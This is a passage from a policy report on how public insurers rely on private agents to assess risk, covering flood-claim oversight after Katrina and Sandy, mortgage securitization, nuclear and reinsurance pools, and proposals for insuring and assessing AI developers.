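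The harshest penalties may be hard to use. Suspending a company that insures much of a state could leave many farmers looking for coverage just before planting. The agreement therefore lets the government corporation waive, reduce or delay a repayment if the program needs the company to keep operating, so a large company could reasonably expect more leniency than a small one. Smaller penalties are easier to impose, especially the deduction for late data, which depends only on a date.

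### Wind or water after Katrina

Homeowners policies generally cover wind damage but not flood damage. A hurricane can cause both, and the company that sold the homeowners policy may also service the federal flood policy on the same house.

Suppose a storm causes $50,000 of wind damage and $40,000 of flood damage, each fully covered by its own policy. The company should pay $50,000 from its own funds and $40,000 from the government's. If it blames everything on the flood, it saves $50,000. Under the fee formula that applied in 2005, it would also receive $1,650 more for handling a larger flood claim. The homeowner still gets $90,000 and has little reason to complain.

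GAO's *National Flood Insurance Program* (2007) calls this an inherent conflict of interest. PropertyCasualty360 reported that critics in Congress accused insurers of improperly blaming most of Katrina's destruction on flooding. FEMA was poorly equipped to judge whether the critics were right. It collected data only on the damage companies attributed to flooding, and its claims form had no way to record that wind had contributed. Its contractors did not systematically track whether a company also insured the same house against wind, and they could not see the instructions companies gave adjusters for telling wind damage from flood damage.

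GAO reviewed 740 files from FEMA's reinspections after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita. In about 26 percent of them, reinspectors attributed the damage to flooding alone, and in 8 percent to wind and flooding together. The other two thirds had no finding on the cause and too little evidence to determine it. Even when reinspectors had found both kinds of damage, the files had too little information to determine how much the wind had caused. FEMA could therefore check that a flood claim was complete without knowing whether the government should have paid it.

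Some of this uncertainty was unavoidable. Many houses had disappeared, and reinspectors often arrived months later, after cleanup and weather had altered the scene. States had waived their usual licensing rules to bring in enough adjusters. To speed up payment, FEMA had also allowed faster methods, such as settling some claims from satellite photographs and flood-depth data without visiting the house. Inexperienced adjusters working under those conditions would have made many mistakes even if no company had wanted to shift its losses.

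GAO asked Congress to give FEMA clear authority to obtain wind claims data and companies' instructions to adjusters. FEMA objected that this would bring "unneeded burden and costs" and that existing oversight was sufficient. GAO replied that FEMA would need the data only for doubtful cases. GAO had the better argument, since a company that handled both the wind and flood claims already had both files and could send FEMA the wind file at little expense.

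### The Rigsby case

The sisters Cori and Kerri Rigsby worked for a firm that supplied claims adjusters to State Farm after Katrina. In April 2006 they sued State Farm under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false demands for federal money. They alleged that State Farm had told them and other adjusters to classify wind damage as flood damage, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds Hurricane Katrina fraud ruling against State Farm* (2016). The sisters had taken thousands of claims documents, which they said proved the company had doctored engineering reports.

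The trial concerned only one house, a waterfront home in Biloxi, Mississippi, that belonged to Thomas and Pamela McIntosh. State Farm had paid them $250,000 in federal money, the most their flood policy allowed. The Rigsbys' experts testified that wind had wrecked the house before the water reached it. In April 2013 the jury found that the flood had done no damage to the property and that the claim was fraudulent.

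State Farm set out several defenses in a later petition to the Supreme Court. Photographs showed severe damage below the flood line, while light fixtures, cabinets and even objects on shelves above it were undisturbed. The supervisor who approved the payment had reviewed the file himself and, State Farm argued, acted in good faith. Kerri Rigsby was one of the adjusters who had inspected the house and recommended paying the full $250,000. The company also pointed out that government investigations had found no evidence that WYO companies were deliberately mishandling flood claims.

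The photographs are hard to reconcile with a finding of no flood damage, but the evidence of fraud went beyond the state of the house. FEMA had authorized a faster claims procedure for houses that had stood in water for a long time or that the flood had washed off their foundations. Other claims needed a line-by-line damage estimate. According to the law firm Lewis Brisbois' *Fifth Circuit Opens The Floodgates*, the appeals court found evidence that State Farm had knowingly misused the faster procedure, and appeared to accept that the company had concealed evidence of wind damage and pressured an engineering firm to change its reports.

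In July 2015 the appeals court upheld the verdict. It also ruled that the trial judge had abused his discretion by refusing the Rigsbys further discovery to look for other false claims, according to Justia's *U.S. 5th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*. (Discovery is the process by which each side obtains documents and testimony from the other.) The discovery ruling exposed State Farm to a much larger case.

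The company then asked the Supreme Court to dismiss the lawsuit because the Rigsbys' lawyer had sent confidential material about the case to journalists. A complaint under the False Claims Act must stay secret at first so that the government can investigate. In December 2016 the Court ruled 8 to 0 that breaking this rule does not require dismissal, according to SCOTUSblog's *State Farm Fire and Casualty Co. v. United States ex rel. Rigsby*. The verdict stood, but the Court did not rule on what had destroyed the house.

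State Farm settled in August 2022, paying the federal government $100 million (Insurance Journal, 2022). It also dropped its claims against the sisters over the documents they had taken, and the other terms are confidential. Triple damages under the False Claims Act would have been only $750,000 plus penalties on the McIntosh claim, so the company was evidently paying to end the risk of many more claims. The settlement doesn't establish how many of those claims were false, and a company may also settle to avoid years of legal costs.

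FEMA had always had the power to audit these claims. For that reason, an insurance expert quoted in The Charlotte Observer's *State Farm will pay $100 million to feds* called both the size of the settlement and the 16 years it took extraordinary. The government might never have recovered the money if two adjusters had not copied files and gone to court.

### Underpaid claims after Sandy

After Hurricane Sandy struck in October 2012, homeowners complained that insurers had paid too little. The federal policy covered only flood damage. According to Insurance Business' *FEMA slammed for lax control over insurers during Sandy*, many homeowners alleged that someone had altered engineering reports so that they no longer attributed the damage to the flood.

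An engineering firm can have good reasons to revise a report. A senior engineer might notice, for example, that a crack in a wall had old paint inside it and could not have come from the storm. There should be a record of who changed the conclusion and why. But DHS OIG found basic gaps in the 190 engineering reports in its sample. Sixty-seven lacked a signature, seal or date. For 12, the responsible engineer had no license in the state where the house stood. These gaps don't prove that anyone changed a conclusion improperly, but they would make an improper change harder to detect.

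FEMA had no formal policy on hiring engineers at the time. In May 2014 it told companies that it preferred licensed engineers and signed reports, and in June 2015 it issued formal guidance on using state-licensed professionals. It then refused to reimburse a company for an engineer without proof of an active license in the right state. When the auditors finished their work, FEMA still had no guidance on hiring surveyors, accountants or other experts.

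A homeowner who disagreed with the company could appeal to FEMA, which would either uphold the company's decision or send the claim back to the same company to reconsider. FEMA couldn't readily count the appeals it had received, and it kept no details of how they ended. Its managers acknowledged that the appeals process had failed to uncover the problems with Sandy claims.

A homeowner's other option was to sue the insurance company, and FEMA reimbursed the company's legal costs. In one case the company's lawyers expected to spend $87,000 on pretrial motions, although the homeowner's policy paid at most $25,000. FEMA required lawyers to submit a plan and budget for every case, but its guidance did not require anyone to review or approve them. FEMA was also supposed to assign a staff lawyer to monitor each case, but it did not have enough staff. It checked bills above $5,000 only for prohibited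 items such as alcohol and duplicate charges. A company could therefore keep fighting a weak case at the government's expense.

In February 2015 FEMA set up a task force to settle the Sandy lawsuits quickly, and offered a new review to every policyholder who believed the company had underpaid. Criticism continued despite the reviews. InsuranceNewsNet's *Pallone Waters and 21 colleagues demand FEMA provide oversight* reprints a letter from members of Congress urging FEMA to meet its legal duty to supervise the companies. Two of them had already met the official in charge to press for faster processing of the remaining Sandy claims. In February 2016 FEMA opened a new appeals branch with its own insurance specialists and lawyers.

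### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

After Katrina, a company that had sold both the flood and homeowners policies on a house could save its own money by paying too much on the flood policy. Underpaying flood claims after Sandy brought no comparable gain. If a company wrongly rejected $50,000 of flood damage, the government kept the $50,000, and the company's overhead fee was $750 lower under the formula FEMA had adopted in 2008. A company that had also sold the homeowners policy would have lost even more by moving the damage to that policy.

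The company accused after Katrina therefore had a strong financial incentive, from its other business, to do what was alleged. The insurers accused after Sandy had no such incentive, so a deliberate scheme to save on claims is less plausible. But they had little to lose by being wrong, and several weaker pressures might have pushed them toward paying too little.

One possible explanation is habit. FEMA tells companies in its regulations to follow their customary business practices, and an ordinary insurer customarily looks hard for damage that its policy doesn't cover. Another is fear of an audit. FEMA's reinspection program checked a sample of claim payments, so an adjuster who paid too much had some chance of being caught, while an underpaid homeowner had to find the mistake and then pursue an appeal that might send the claim back to the same company. An engineering firm might also have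 thought, rightly or wrongly, that insurers would give more work to engineers who found less flood damage. The evidence for these explanations is less direct than the McIntosh file.

Cutting the fee would not have solved either problem. For Katrina claims, FEMA needed to know how much the company stood to pay on its other policy. For Sandy claims, it needed to check for underpayments as seriously as overpayments, and to let someone other than the original company reconsider a denial.

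### Warning signs

An overseer could have noticed several of these problems earlier:

| Warning sign | Why it matters | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The same company covers wind and flood | It can move its own losses to the government | Both claim files for the house |
| A company uses the fast procedure for a house that is still on its foundation | The procedure skips the detailed estimate | How long water stood in the house |
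| An engineering report changes or lacks a signature | The final version may not be the inspector's opinion | All drafts, and a call to the inspector |
| Expert bills cluster just below the approval limit | Companies may be avoiding review | A random sample of bills below the limit |
| A company reports no instances of a common expense | It may have misunderstood the rules | A sample of its reopened claims |
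| Appeals cluster around one company or engineering firm | One source may be making the same error repeatedly | Other claims from that source |
| Defense costs exceed the amount in dispute | The company may be fighting because the government pays | The case budget, before the lawyers start work |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so it should lead to a closer look before any penalty. Spotting most of them also requires comparing files across companies, which FEMA could not easily do while its staff and contractors kept separate records.

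After Katrina, FEMA could have run a simple test for the first sign. It had flood-depth data for many neighborhoods and knew what each company had paid. It could have compared flood payments on similar houses that had stood in the same depth of water, separating those whose flood insurer also covered wind from those with a different wind insurer. If payments had been consistently higher in the first group, FEMA would have known which companies' files to open first. It mainly lacked a record of which company had sold each homeowners policy.

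## Whether bearing losses makes insurers more careful

A public insurer that can't see how carefully its servicing agent works could make the agent pay part of every loss. The share large enough to encourage care depends on what careful work costs and how much harm it prevents. For a rare catastrophe, that share may be more than most agents could pay.

### How large a share is enough

The $200 inspection in the earlier example paid for itself when the agent's loss share, multiplied by the expected loss it prevented, exceeded its cost. For a rare catastrophe, the expected loss prevented is the fall in the yearly probability (Δ*p*) times the size of the loss (*L*). A careful review that costs *c* therefore pays for itself when

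*s* × Δ*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a public reinsurer covers an AI developer against a $50 billion loss that has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year. A careful review costs $5 million and leads to changes that lower the chance to 0.8 percent. This reduces expected losses by $100 million a year, twenty times the cost of the review. An agent that pays for the review but bears no share of the loss gets none of that saving. It would have to bear more than 5 percent of the loss, or $2.5 billion, to expect to save more than it spent.

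The answer is very sensitive to how much the review achieves, which is hard to measure for an event that may never have happened before:

| Yearly chance after the review | Expected saving | Loss share needed | Agent's payment if the loss occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | $100m | 5% | $2.5bn |
| 0.9% | $50m | 10% | $5bn |
| 0.98% | $10m | 50% | $25bn |
| 0.99% | $5m | 100% | $50bn |

The agent can bear a smaller share if the improvement lasts. If the chance stayed at 0.8 percent for three years and the agent kept the account throughout, a share of about 1.7 percent would be enough. The share must be larger if the agent earns its fee only on the policies it issues, because it then loses the fee when a review ends in refusal, as flood insurers lose their allowances on an ineligible building. With a $10 million fee and a one-in-ten chance of refusal, the expected loss of the fee raises what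 the review costs the agent to $6 million and the required share to 6 percent.

### When the agent can't pay its share

A contract can assign an agent 5 percent of a $50 billion loss, but an agent with $500 million of capital can't pay $2.5 billion. It would go bankrupt and leave the public insurer with the other $2 billion. The most that a careful review can save this agent is 0.2 percent of $500 million, or $1 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $5 million. If *K* is the agent's capital, the condition becomes

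Δ*p* × min(*sL*, *K*) > *c*,

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. In the example, the agent needs more than $2.5 billion of capital whatever the contract says. For the agent with $500 million, a 50 percent share is no more of an incentive than a 1 percent share.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it gets worse as the possible loss grows. If the catastrophe would cost $500 billion, the review would reduce total expected losses by $1 billion a year, but it would still save this agent only $1 million. A large insurer could create the same problem by taking on the work through a subsidiary with little capital of its own.

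The formula leaves out some of the ways bankruptcy affects people. Managers who would lose their jobs may be more careful than it predicts, and the owners of a company already close to insolvency have even less to lose than it implies.

### Lenders who sold their mortgages

The best-known test of the idea comes from American mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis. A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults. Many lenders instead sold their loans to be pooled into securities for investors (securitization), which passed on most of the risk, much as a flood insurer passes its claims to FEMA.

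*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) compared loans to nearly identical borrowers, some of which were easier to sell than others. This avoided a direct comparison of sold loans with kept ones, which may differ in other ways. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, had cautioned against lending to people with credit scores below 620. According to the study, private investors followed the same rule of thumb, so a lender could sell a loan to someone with a score of 621 more easily than an almost equally risky loan to someone with 619.

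Keys and colleagues studied more than a million home purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans that required little documentation from the borrower, they found more than twice as many securitized loans just above the cutoff as just below it. The loans just above the cutoff were more likely to default within two years, although they should have been slightly safer. The difference was 10 to 25 percent of the average default rate of 5 percent, or roughly half a percentage point to one point.

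For loans with full documentation, the relevant cutoff was 600. The number of securitized loans also doubled there, but defaults did not differ significantly. Keys and colleagues explain this by distinguishing "hard" information, such as a credit score, from "soft" information, such as the likely stability of the borrower's income. Investors relied on hard information when buying loans, so a lender that expected to sell a loan had little reason to collect soft information. When a loan was fully documented, there was less soft information left to collect. If this is right, removing a firm's share of losses does the most damage where its work depends on judgment.

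Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, dispute this research design, arguing that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told lenders to examine applicants below the cutoff more closely. A lender following that guideline would check a borrower with a credit score of 619 more carefully than one with 621, even if it planned to keep both loans.

Their data included loans that lenders kept, which the main dataset in the earlier study did not. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620 and again at 660, but the share of loans sold did not. If lenders were no more likely to sell the loans just above the cutoff, selling can't explain why those loans did worse. The cutoffs also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for mortgage securities had shut down.

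The two sides also disagree about laws against predatory lending that New Jersey and Georgia passed and then repealed. Keys and colleagues treated the laws as temporarily making loans harder to sell, and found that the jump at 620 shrank while they were in force. Bubb and Kaufman answer that the laws restricted risky lending directly, and estimate that they did not change the proportion of loans sold.

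Keys and colleagues replied that their critics had mixed two separate markets, one for loans bound for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one for loans bound for private investors. Bubb and Kaufman found that the markets overlapped, because 18 percent of the loans in one of their main samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, a later study by Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), included loans that banks had kept. It again found an effect on screening for subprime loans with little documentation, and linked the effect to how many loans lenders sold and how quickly they sold them.

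The missing jump in the proportion sold is a serious problem for the original test, but it doesn't show that lenders who sold their loans were as careful as lenders who kept them. Bubb and Kaufman accept that selling creates a bad incentive, but think buyers limited it with measures such as audits, underwriting software, and clauses that made lenders buy back loans that defaulted soon after the sale. They read the cutoffs as evidence that large buyers could, to some extent, control how sellers screened borrowers. That is encouraging for a public insurer, although Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could base their rule on credit scores, which almost every borrower has.

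Congress accepted the theory that lenders need a stake when it passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required securitizers or lenders to keep a 5 percent interest in the mortgages they securitize. That share gives a lender only a weak incentive to check a single mortgage. Suppose a check lowers the chance of default by one percentage point and a default would cost $80,000. The check saves $800 on average, of which the lender's 5 percent is $40, so the lender would skip any check that cost more than that. The same share was just enough to justify the $5 million review only because that review saved twenty times what it cost.

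### Insurers that write policies on others' capital

Some insurers are in much the same position as a mortgage lender that sells its loans. States run residual markets for drivers and employers that ordinary insurers turn down. In many of these markets, a few insurers act as servicing carriers, which issue policies and handle claims for a fee while a pool of the state's insurers pays the losses. A servicing carrier that also belongs to the pool bears part of those losses. If its share is 10 percent, it saves 10 cents for each dollar of claims it prevents, well below the 40 cents that would justify the $200 inspection.

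New Jersey's auto insurance pool relied on servicing carriers in the 1980s and ended the decade more than $3 billion in debt. The state kept premiums close to what ordinary drivers paid, though the pool's customers were worse risks, so the pool would have lost heavily even if every carrier had handled claims perfectly.

Managing general agents have more discretion than servicing carriers. They choose which risks to accept and what to charge for the insurer named on the policy. The three largest residential private flood insurers write their flood coverage through managing general agents, according to Clark, while the largest commercial insurers generally underwrite it themselves.

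The investors and reinsurers who provide the capital can be far removed from the person who chooses which houses to insure. Clark describes one managing general agent with a combined homeowners and flood product. Twelve reinsurers each took a fixed percentage of its business, 42 covered its catastrophe losses, and investors in a catastrophe bond took some of the risk.

By Clark's figures, claims from 2021 through 2025 came to about 56 percent of premium in private residential flood insurance and about 40 percent in commercial. This difference is consistent with managing general agents being less careful, but it could also arise because homes and commercial buildings differ in location, cover and exposure to particular hurricanes. A fair test would compare similar houses insured with and without managing general agents.

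Insurers often pay managing general agents a profit commission, a bonus that rises when claims are low. This can encourage care over ordinary claims, which arrive every year, but it does almost nothing to encourage care over a rare catastrophe. In the AI example, a careful agent would earn its bonus in 99.2 percent of years and a careless one in 99 percent. With a $10 million bonus, the careful agent would earn an average of only $20,000 more a year.

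Delegation has gone badly wrong before. Transit Casualty, which had let managing general agents write policies in its name, collapsed in 1985. State regulators later drew up a model law requiring insurers to inspect these agents' operations at least twice a year. Insurers and reinsurers still delegate this work, so they evidently believe that supervision and the prospect of repeat business can keep an agent careful enough.

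### Engineers who work for the risk bearers

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers that sells liability cover to US nuclear power plants, comes closer to what a public reinsurer of AI developers might want. Its members pay claims from their own capital, and its engineers inspect the plants.

However, the pool's members bear only the first part of the losses from a large accident. Since 2024 the pool has covered up to $500 million per site. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the companies that run reactors would together pay roughly the next $16 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about anything beyond that. The insurers would therefore bear 1 percent of the losses from a $50 billion accident. With the same invented probabilities as before, an inspection program that prevented a fifth of such accidents would save the pool $1 million a year. Smaller claims, such as those from workers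 exposed to radiation, fall entirely within the pool's cover and give it a better reason to send engineers.

So insurers with money at stake will pay for specialists. It is much harder to know how many accidents the specialists have prevented, because federal regulators inspect the same plants and the owners have their own reasons to be careful. A bad accident could cost an owner a reactor worth billions, and the owners have reason to watch one another because all of them would pay for one company's disaster.

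### FEMA's reinsurance purchases

The flood program has also used private capital, but from reinsurers rather than its servicing agents. Laws passed in 2012 and 2014 gave FEMA clear authority to buy reinsurance, and it made its first large purchase in January 2017. Reinsurers agree to pay a percentage of the program's losses from a single flood once those losses pass a threshold.

In its latest announced reinsurance placement, for 2025, FEMA bought $757.8 million of cover from 27 reinsurers for a premium of $139.9 million (FEMA, 2025). The reinsurers agreed to pay about 12 percent of losses between $7 billion and $9 billion and about 26 percent of losses between $9 billion and $11 billion. If a flood had cost the program $10 billion, they would have paid about $499 million, and FEMA would have had to cover the rest.

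That cover ended on January 1, 2026, and FEMA does not seem to have replaced it. Artemis' *FEMA discloses Quantedge as fronted investor in 2025 traditional reinsurance program* (2025) noted that FEMA had published no notice of a 2026 purchase, and a later Artemis article, *FloodSmart Re cat bonds extended further*, still found no sign of one. In July 2026, Clark put the total cover since 2017 at $9.26 billion, which almost exactly matches the purchases through 2025.

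FEMA also used to sponsor catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if the program's losses from a named storm pass a set amount. It halted work on a new one in March 2025, which Artemis attributes to closer scrutiny of agencies' budgets. The $575 million bond from 2024 runs until March 2027.

#### What the price tells FEMA

These assessments come from companies with money to lose, so their prices might indicate flood risk. The table shows premiums as a share of coverage for several years, using figures from the Congressional Research Service and, for 2024, FEMA (2024).

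| Year | Losses covered | Cover | Premium | Premium per dollar of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $4bn to $8bn | $1,042m | $150.0m | 14.4 cents |
| 2022 | $4bn to $10bn | $1,064m | $171.9m | 16.2 cents |
| 2023 | $7bn to $11bn | $502.5m | $90.2m | 18.0 cents |
| 2024 | $7bn to $11bn | $619.5m | $121.1m | 19.5 cents |
| 2025 | $7bn to $11bn | $757.8m | $139.9m | 18.5 cents |

The chance of a full payout is probably well below the 18.5 percent that a price of 18.5 cents might suggest. FEMA has cited modeling that puts the yearly chance of a coastal flood at least as costly as Hurricane Sandy ($9.8 billion) at 2 to 5 percent. Even if the chance were 5 percent and every such flood exhausted the 2025 cover, reinsurers would pay an average of only $38 million a year for them. Floods costing between $7 billion and $9.8 billion would add to that average, but probably not enough to bring it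 near the $139.9 million premium. *The National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP), Reinsurance and Catastrophe Bonds* (Horn and Webel 2024) points out that the premium also has to cover the reinsurers' expenses and profit.

The changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023 the threshold rose from $4 billion to $7 billion, so a payout became less likely, yet each dollar of cover cost more. The price then fell in 2025, a few months after Hurricane Helene caused the program one of its largest losses. Reinsurers may have revised their models, but the supply of capital probably mattered too. The number of participating reinsurers rose from 18 to 27 that year (Gallin 2025, *FEMA saw 50% rise in number of participating reinsurers*).

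Catastrophe bonds give more detailed evidence, because investors trade them after a storm. The program's loss from Helene was estimated at a little over $7 billion. Artemis reported bids of about 40 to 50 cents on the dollar for notes that start to lose money at $7 billion, while notes with a threshold of $8 billion had traded above face value. These prices show that investors were attentive, but they were estimating the cost of a flood that had already happened, which is much easier than judging the chance of the next one.

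#### Whether it changes anyone's conduct

The purchases may have changed FEMA's work. Clark says that the broker's analysts converted FEMA's old records into standard data for catastrophe models and helped FEMA develop ways to base each policy's rate on the property's risk. Clark's firm has earned fees as FEMA's broker, so it has a reason to stress this. Congress had also ordered a study of the program's flood risk in 2013, so some of the improvement might have happened without the purchases. FEMA may still have learned more from preparing its records for skeptical outsiders than from the price.

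Reinsurance has almost no effect on how careful homeowners and Write Your Own companies are. The 2025 reinsurance premium came to about $30 for each federal policy. FEMA pays it from a reserve fund that it finances partly with an 18 percent charge on every policy's premium, so the reinsurers give no discount to an owner who raises a furnace out of the basement or an insurer that inspects houses carefully.

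Each reinsurer has little reason to look for improvements itself. If the 27 companies had split the 2025 cover equally, each would have had $28 million at risk. A measure that cut the chance of a full payout by 0.2 percentage points would have reduced each company's expected losses by $56,000 a year. Spreading a loss among so many companies makes it more likely that all of them can pay, but each gains little from prevention and is tempted to let the others pay for it. The nuclear pool deals with this by employing engineers on behalf of all its members.

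Horn and Webel report that FEMA paid $2.275 billion in reinsurance premiums from 2017 to March 2024 and recovered $1.042 billion, all of it after Hurricane Harvey. (The Congressional Research Service later reported a claim of $36.3 million for Hurricane Ian.) They do not count this as a failure, since reinsurance is meant to limit the damage from a terrible year and reduce the need to borrow. Those are good reasons to buy it even if reinsurers don't make anyone more careful.

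### Care without a loss share

Making an agent share losses is also an expensive way to make it careful. In the AI example, the agent needs $2.5 billion of capital at risk to justify a $5 million review. If its shareholders want a return five percentage points above the safe interest rate, and the capital backs nothing else, that costs $125 million a year, which is more than the $100 million the review saves. An insurer that could use the same capital to back unrelated risks would charge less, but the public insurer should compare that charge with the cost of paying for the review directly and checking that it happened.

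Future business can replace some of the capital. Suppose the agent expects profits worth $500 million from keeping the contract. If only a catastrophe could expose a skipped review, those profits would give it no more reason to be careful than $500 million of capital would. But if the public insurer has a better than 1 percent chance of discovering the omission in an ordinary year, and would then end the contract, skipping a $5 million review would lose the agent more than it saves, on average. Reputation encourages care most when someone can recognize poor work before a disaster. FEMA's power to cancel a flood insurer's contract gave insurers less reason to be careful while FEMA made so little use of its own reviews.

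Professional duty can help for similar reasons. An engineer who signs a report puts their license at risk, no matter who pays the claim. But this works only if the profession agrees on what a competent report looks like and clients insist on getting one. Flood insurers did not always insist on this after Hurricane Sandy.

Legal liability resembles a loss share because the damages grow with the harm, and under either one the agent can pay no more than its capital. Unlike a loss share, liability should not make an agent pay if it was careful but unlucky. But someone must prove the carelessness, and the State Farm case took 16 years. A contract that reimburses the agent's legal costs and judgments, as FEMA's often does, removes much of the remaining incentive to be careful.

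### Pricing the danger or leaving it out

An agent with its own money at risk may also protect itself without making anything safer. With a 5 percent share of the $50 billion loss and a 1 percent chance that it happens, the agent expects to lose $25 million a year. The careful review reduces that by $5 million. An exclusion for that kind of loss would eliminate all $25 million but leave the chance of the catastrophe at 1 percent. The agent would have to give up the premium for covering the loss, but if that premium is too low, or the agent can't tell whether it is, the exclusion will look attractive.

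Private flood insurers show the same preference. The FEMA Review Council has proposed that private insurers take over federal policies. If they did, they might choose the less risky properties and leave the most flood-prone ones with the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). A private insurer can also decline to renew a policy if it decides the risk has grown, whereas FEMA can't refuse to insure a property for being likely to flood.

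Much of flood damage prevention depends on public authority. Communities must adopt floodplain standards before their residents can buy federal flood insurance, and the program offers discounts of 5 to 45 percent where a community does more than the minimum. An insurance industry representative told a Senate committee in May 2025 that this was "something the private sector could never replace". Crop insurers do bear a share of losses, but the way they sort policies does not change how risky the farms are.

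Premiums can reduce danger if they fall when the customer becomes safer. Suppose the AI developer pays a premium equal to its expected loss, which is $500 million a year when the chance of a loss is 1 percent. If safety changes costing $60 million a year would lower the chance to 0.8 percent and the premium to $400 million, the developer would save $40 million a year by making them. The insurer has to be able to verify the changes and free to lower the premium. Insurers in the federal flood and crop programs can't lower their premiums.

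## What assessing an AI developer would require

Several writers have proposed that the US government reinsure the largest losses from AI. Their plans are fairly detailed about who would pay for a disaster and much vaguer about who would examine the developers beforehand.

### Who would do the assessing

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) counts crop and flood insurance among its precedents and proposes three tiers: mandatory private liability insurance for developers, an industry pool for recurring losses, and federal reinsurance for catastrophes. The abstract mentions "adaptive eligibility criteria" but does not specify who would set them or check that a developer meets them. The insurer that sells the first tier is the obvious candidate, but it may keep little of the risk it assesses if the pool takes the recurring losses and the government takes the catastrophes.

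A backstop modeled on nuclear insurance is one of four recommendations in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Private insurers would pay first, then the AI industry, then the federal government. Governments would also license independent organizations to check AI systems against technical standards. (Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this verification idea, sponsored the work.) Insurers could use the verifiers' findings and would still pay claims on their policies with their own money. This provides for assessment at the private layer, but the plan gives nobody the job of judging how likely a developer is to cause a loss that reaches the federal layer.

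Developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) compares this to credit rating before the 2008 crisis, when agencies had reason to be lenient because issuers of securities could shop around. Weil, a law professor, would make developers buy liability insurance and have the insurers assess them, since an insurer that misjudges a developer loses money. He accepts that this works only for losses that insurers can afford. For an extreme catastrophe, he thinks they would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

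*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the work. Its 37 authors include Weil and people from Anthropic, OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several insurers. The lead author's firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells AI insurance. For catastrophes, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop. Private insurers would cover a first layer and help with pricing and claims, while governments would supply most of the money for the largest losses. Of the proposals, this comes closest to hiring insurers as servicing agents. The insurers would risk their own money in the first layer, which is a small part of a very large loss.

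Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want to copy a yearly exercise from the federal terrorism insurance program. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack, and insurers estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centers in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware. A similar exercise for AI would make good use of insurers' skill at estimating damage, and it would be cheap, since the terrorism program costs between $4 million and $7 million a year to run. But insurers would only be estimating the cost of a given event, and the proposal includes no assessment of whether one developer is more likely than another to cause it.

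None of these backstops exists yet. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) says this is because no AI failure has hit many insurers at once and forced the government and the industry to agree on a solution.

### The work, step by step

Trout and colleagues mainly describe how to insure companies that use AI agents, but they expect many of the same tasks to apply to companies that build the models.

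An assessor would begin by obtaining the developer's internal records, including the results of tests before release, logs of incidents and near misses, and controls on who can access the model. The assessor would also ask who is in charge of safety and what powers they have. The assessor needs a right to see the original records because applicants often answer questionnaires incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose. A discussion draft in Congress would have required large developers to give their verifiers unredacted material, according to CSIS. Weil reports that its successor, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House in July 2026.

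The assessor would then test the model and its safeguards. Standard benchmarks allow comparisons between models but reveal little about a particular use. Performance evaluations measure how often a system fails under expected conditions. In red teaming, testers try to make it fail, which gives some idea of how bad a failure could be. How much the assessor learns from these tests depends on the access the developer grants. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate the most advanced models because releases were restricted and the models had outgrown public benchmarks.

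Next, the assessor has to turn the findings into an estimate of losses. Trout and colleagues offer a formula that can be shortened to

premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments ÷ (1 − profit margin).

The adjustments reflect the system's design and safeguards, the industry that uses it, and the risk that one failure harms many customers at once. Suppose an airline's AI agent decides a million refund requests a year. If tests show that it gets one in 10,000 wrong, at an average cost of $200 per error, the expected loss is $20,000. With a 20 percent profit margin and no adjustments, the premium is $25,000.

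A developer's worst losses are harder to fit into this formula, because nobody can run a million trials of a catastrophe and past losses won't help much. In the earlier example, a careful review cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion loss from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. Telling those two rates apart from loss records alone would take about 35,000 years of records at each rate, using a standard statistical test (5 percent significance, 80 percent power). The assessor would have to rely on scenarios, near misses and tests of dangerous capabilities, and converting those into a yearly probability takes a lot of judgment. The assessor would also have to allow for losses that arrive together. Three companies' models account for more than 80 percent of deployments, so a single defect could harm thousands of businesses at once.

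Setting conditions is simpler. The assessor might require the developer to fix a weakness before cover begins, or to cut off internet access whenever it tests a model's hacking skills. Nuclear insurers have used engineers' safety reports to vary premiums by up to about 40 percent, which suggests how much a good report might be worth to a developer.

The assessor has to keep up with the technology between renewals. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months. At that rate, task length grows eightfold during a one-year policy. Weil would have the insurer reassess a developer when it trains a new frontier model, releases a model's weights for anyone to download, or finds capabilities beyond those already evaluated. An insurer covering an airline could check the airline's use of AI against data from the company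 that supplies the model, but an insurer covering the supplier would not have that independent source.

After an incident, investigators have to reconstruct what the model saw and did, work out why, and examine the company's decisions, such as whether managers ignored a warning. Lawyers may want to limit the written record, because a frank report can become evidence of negligence. Trout and colleagues think such limits have already kept cyber insurers from learning as much as they could have from past attacks.

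### Relying on the developer's own eyes

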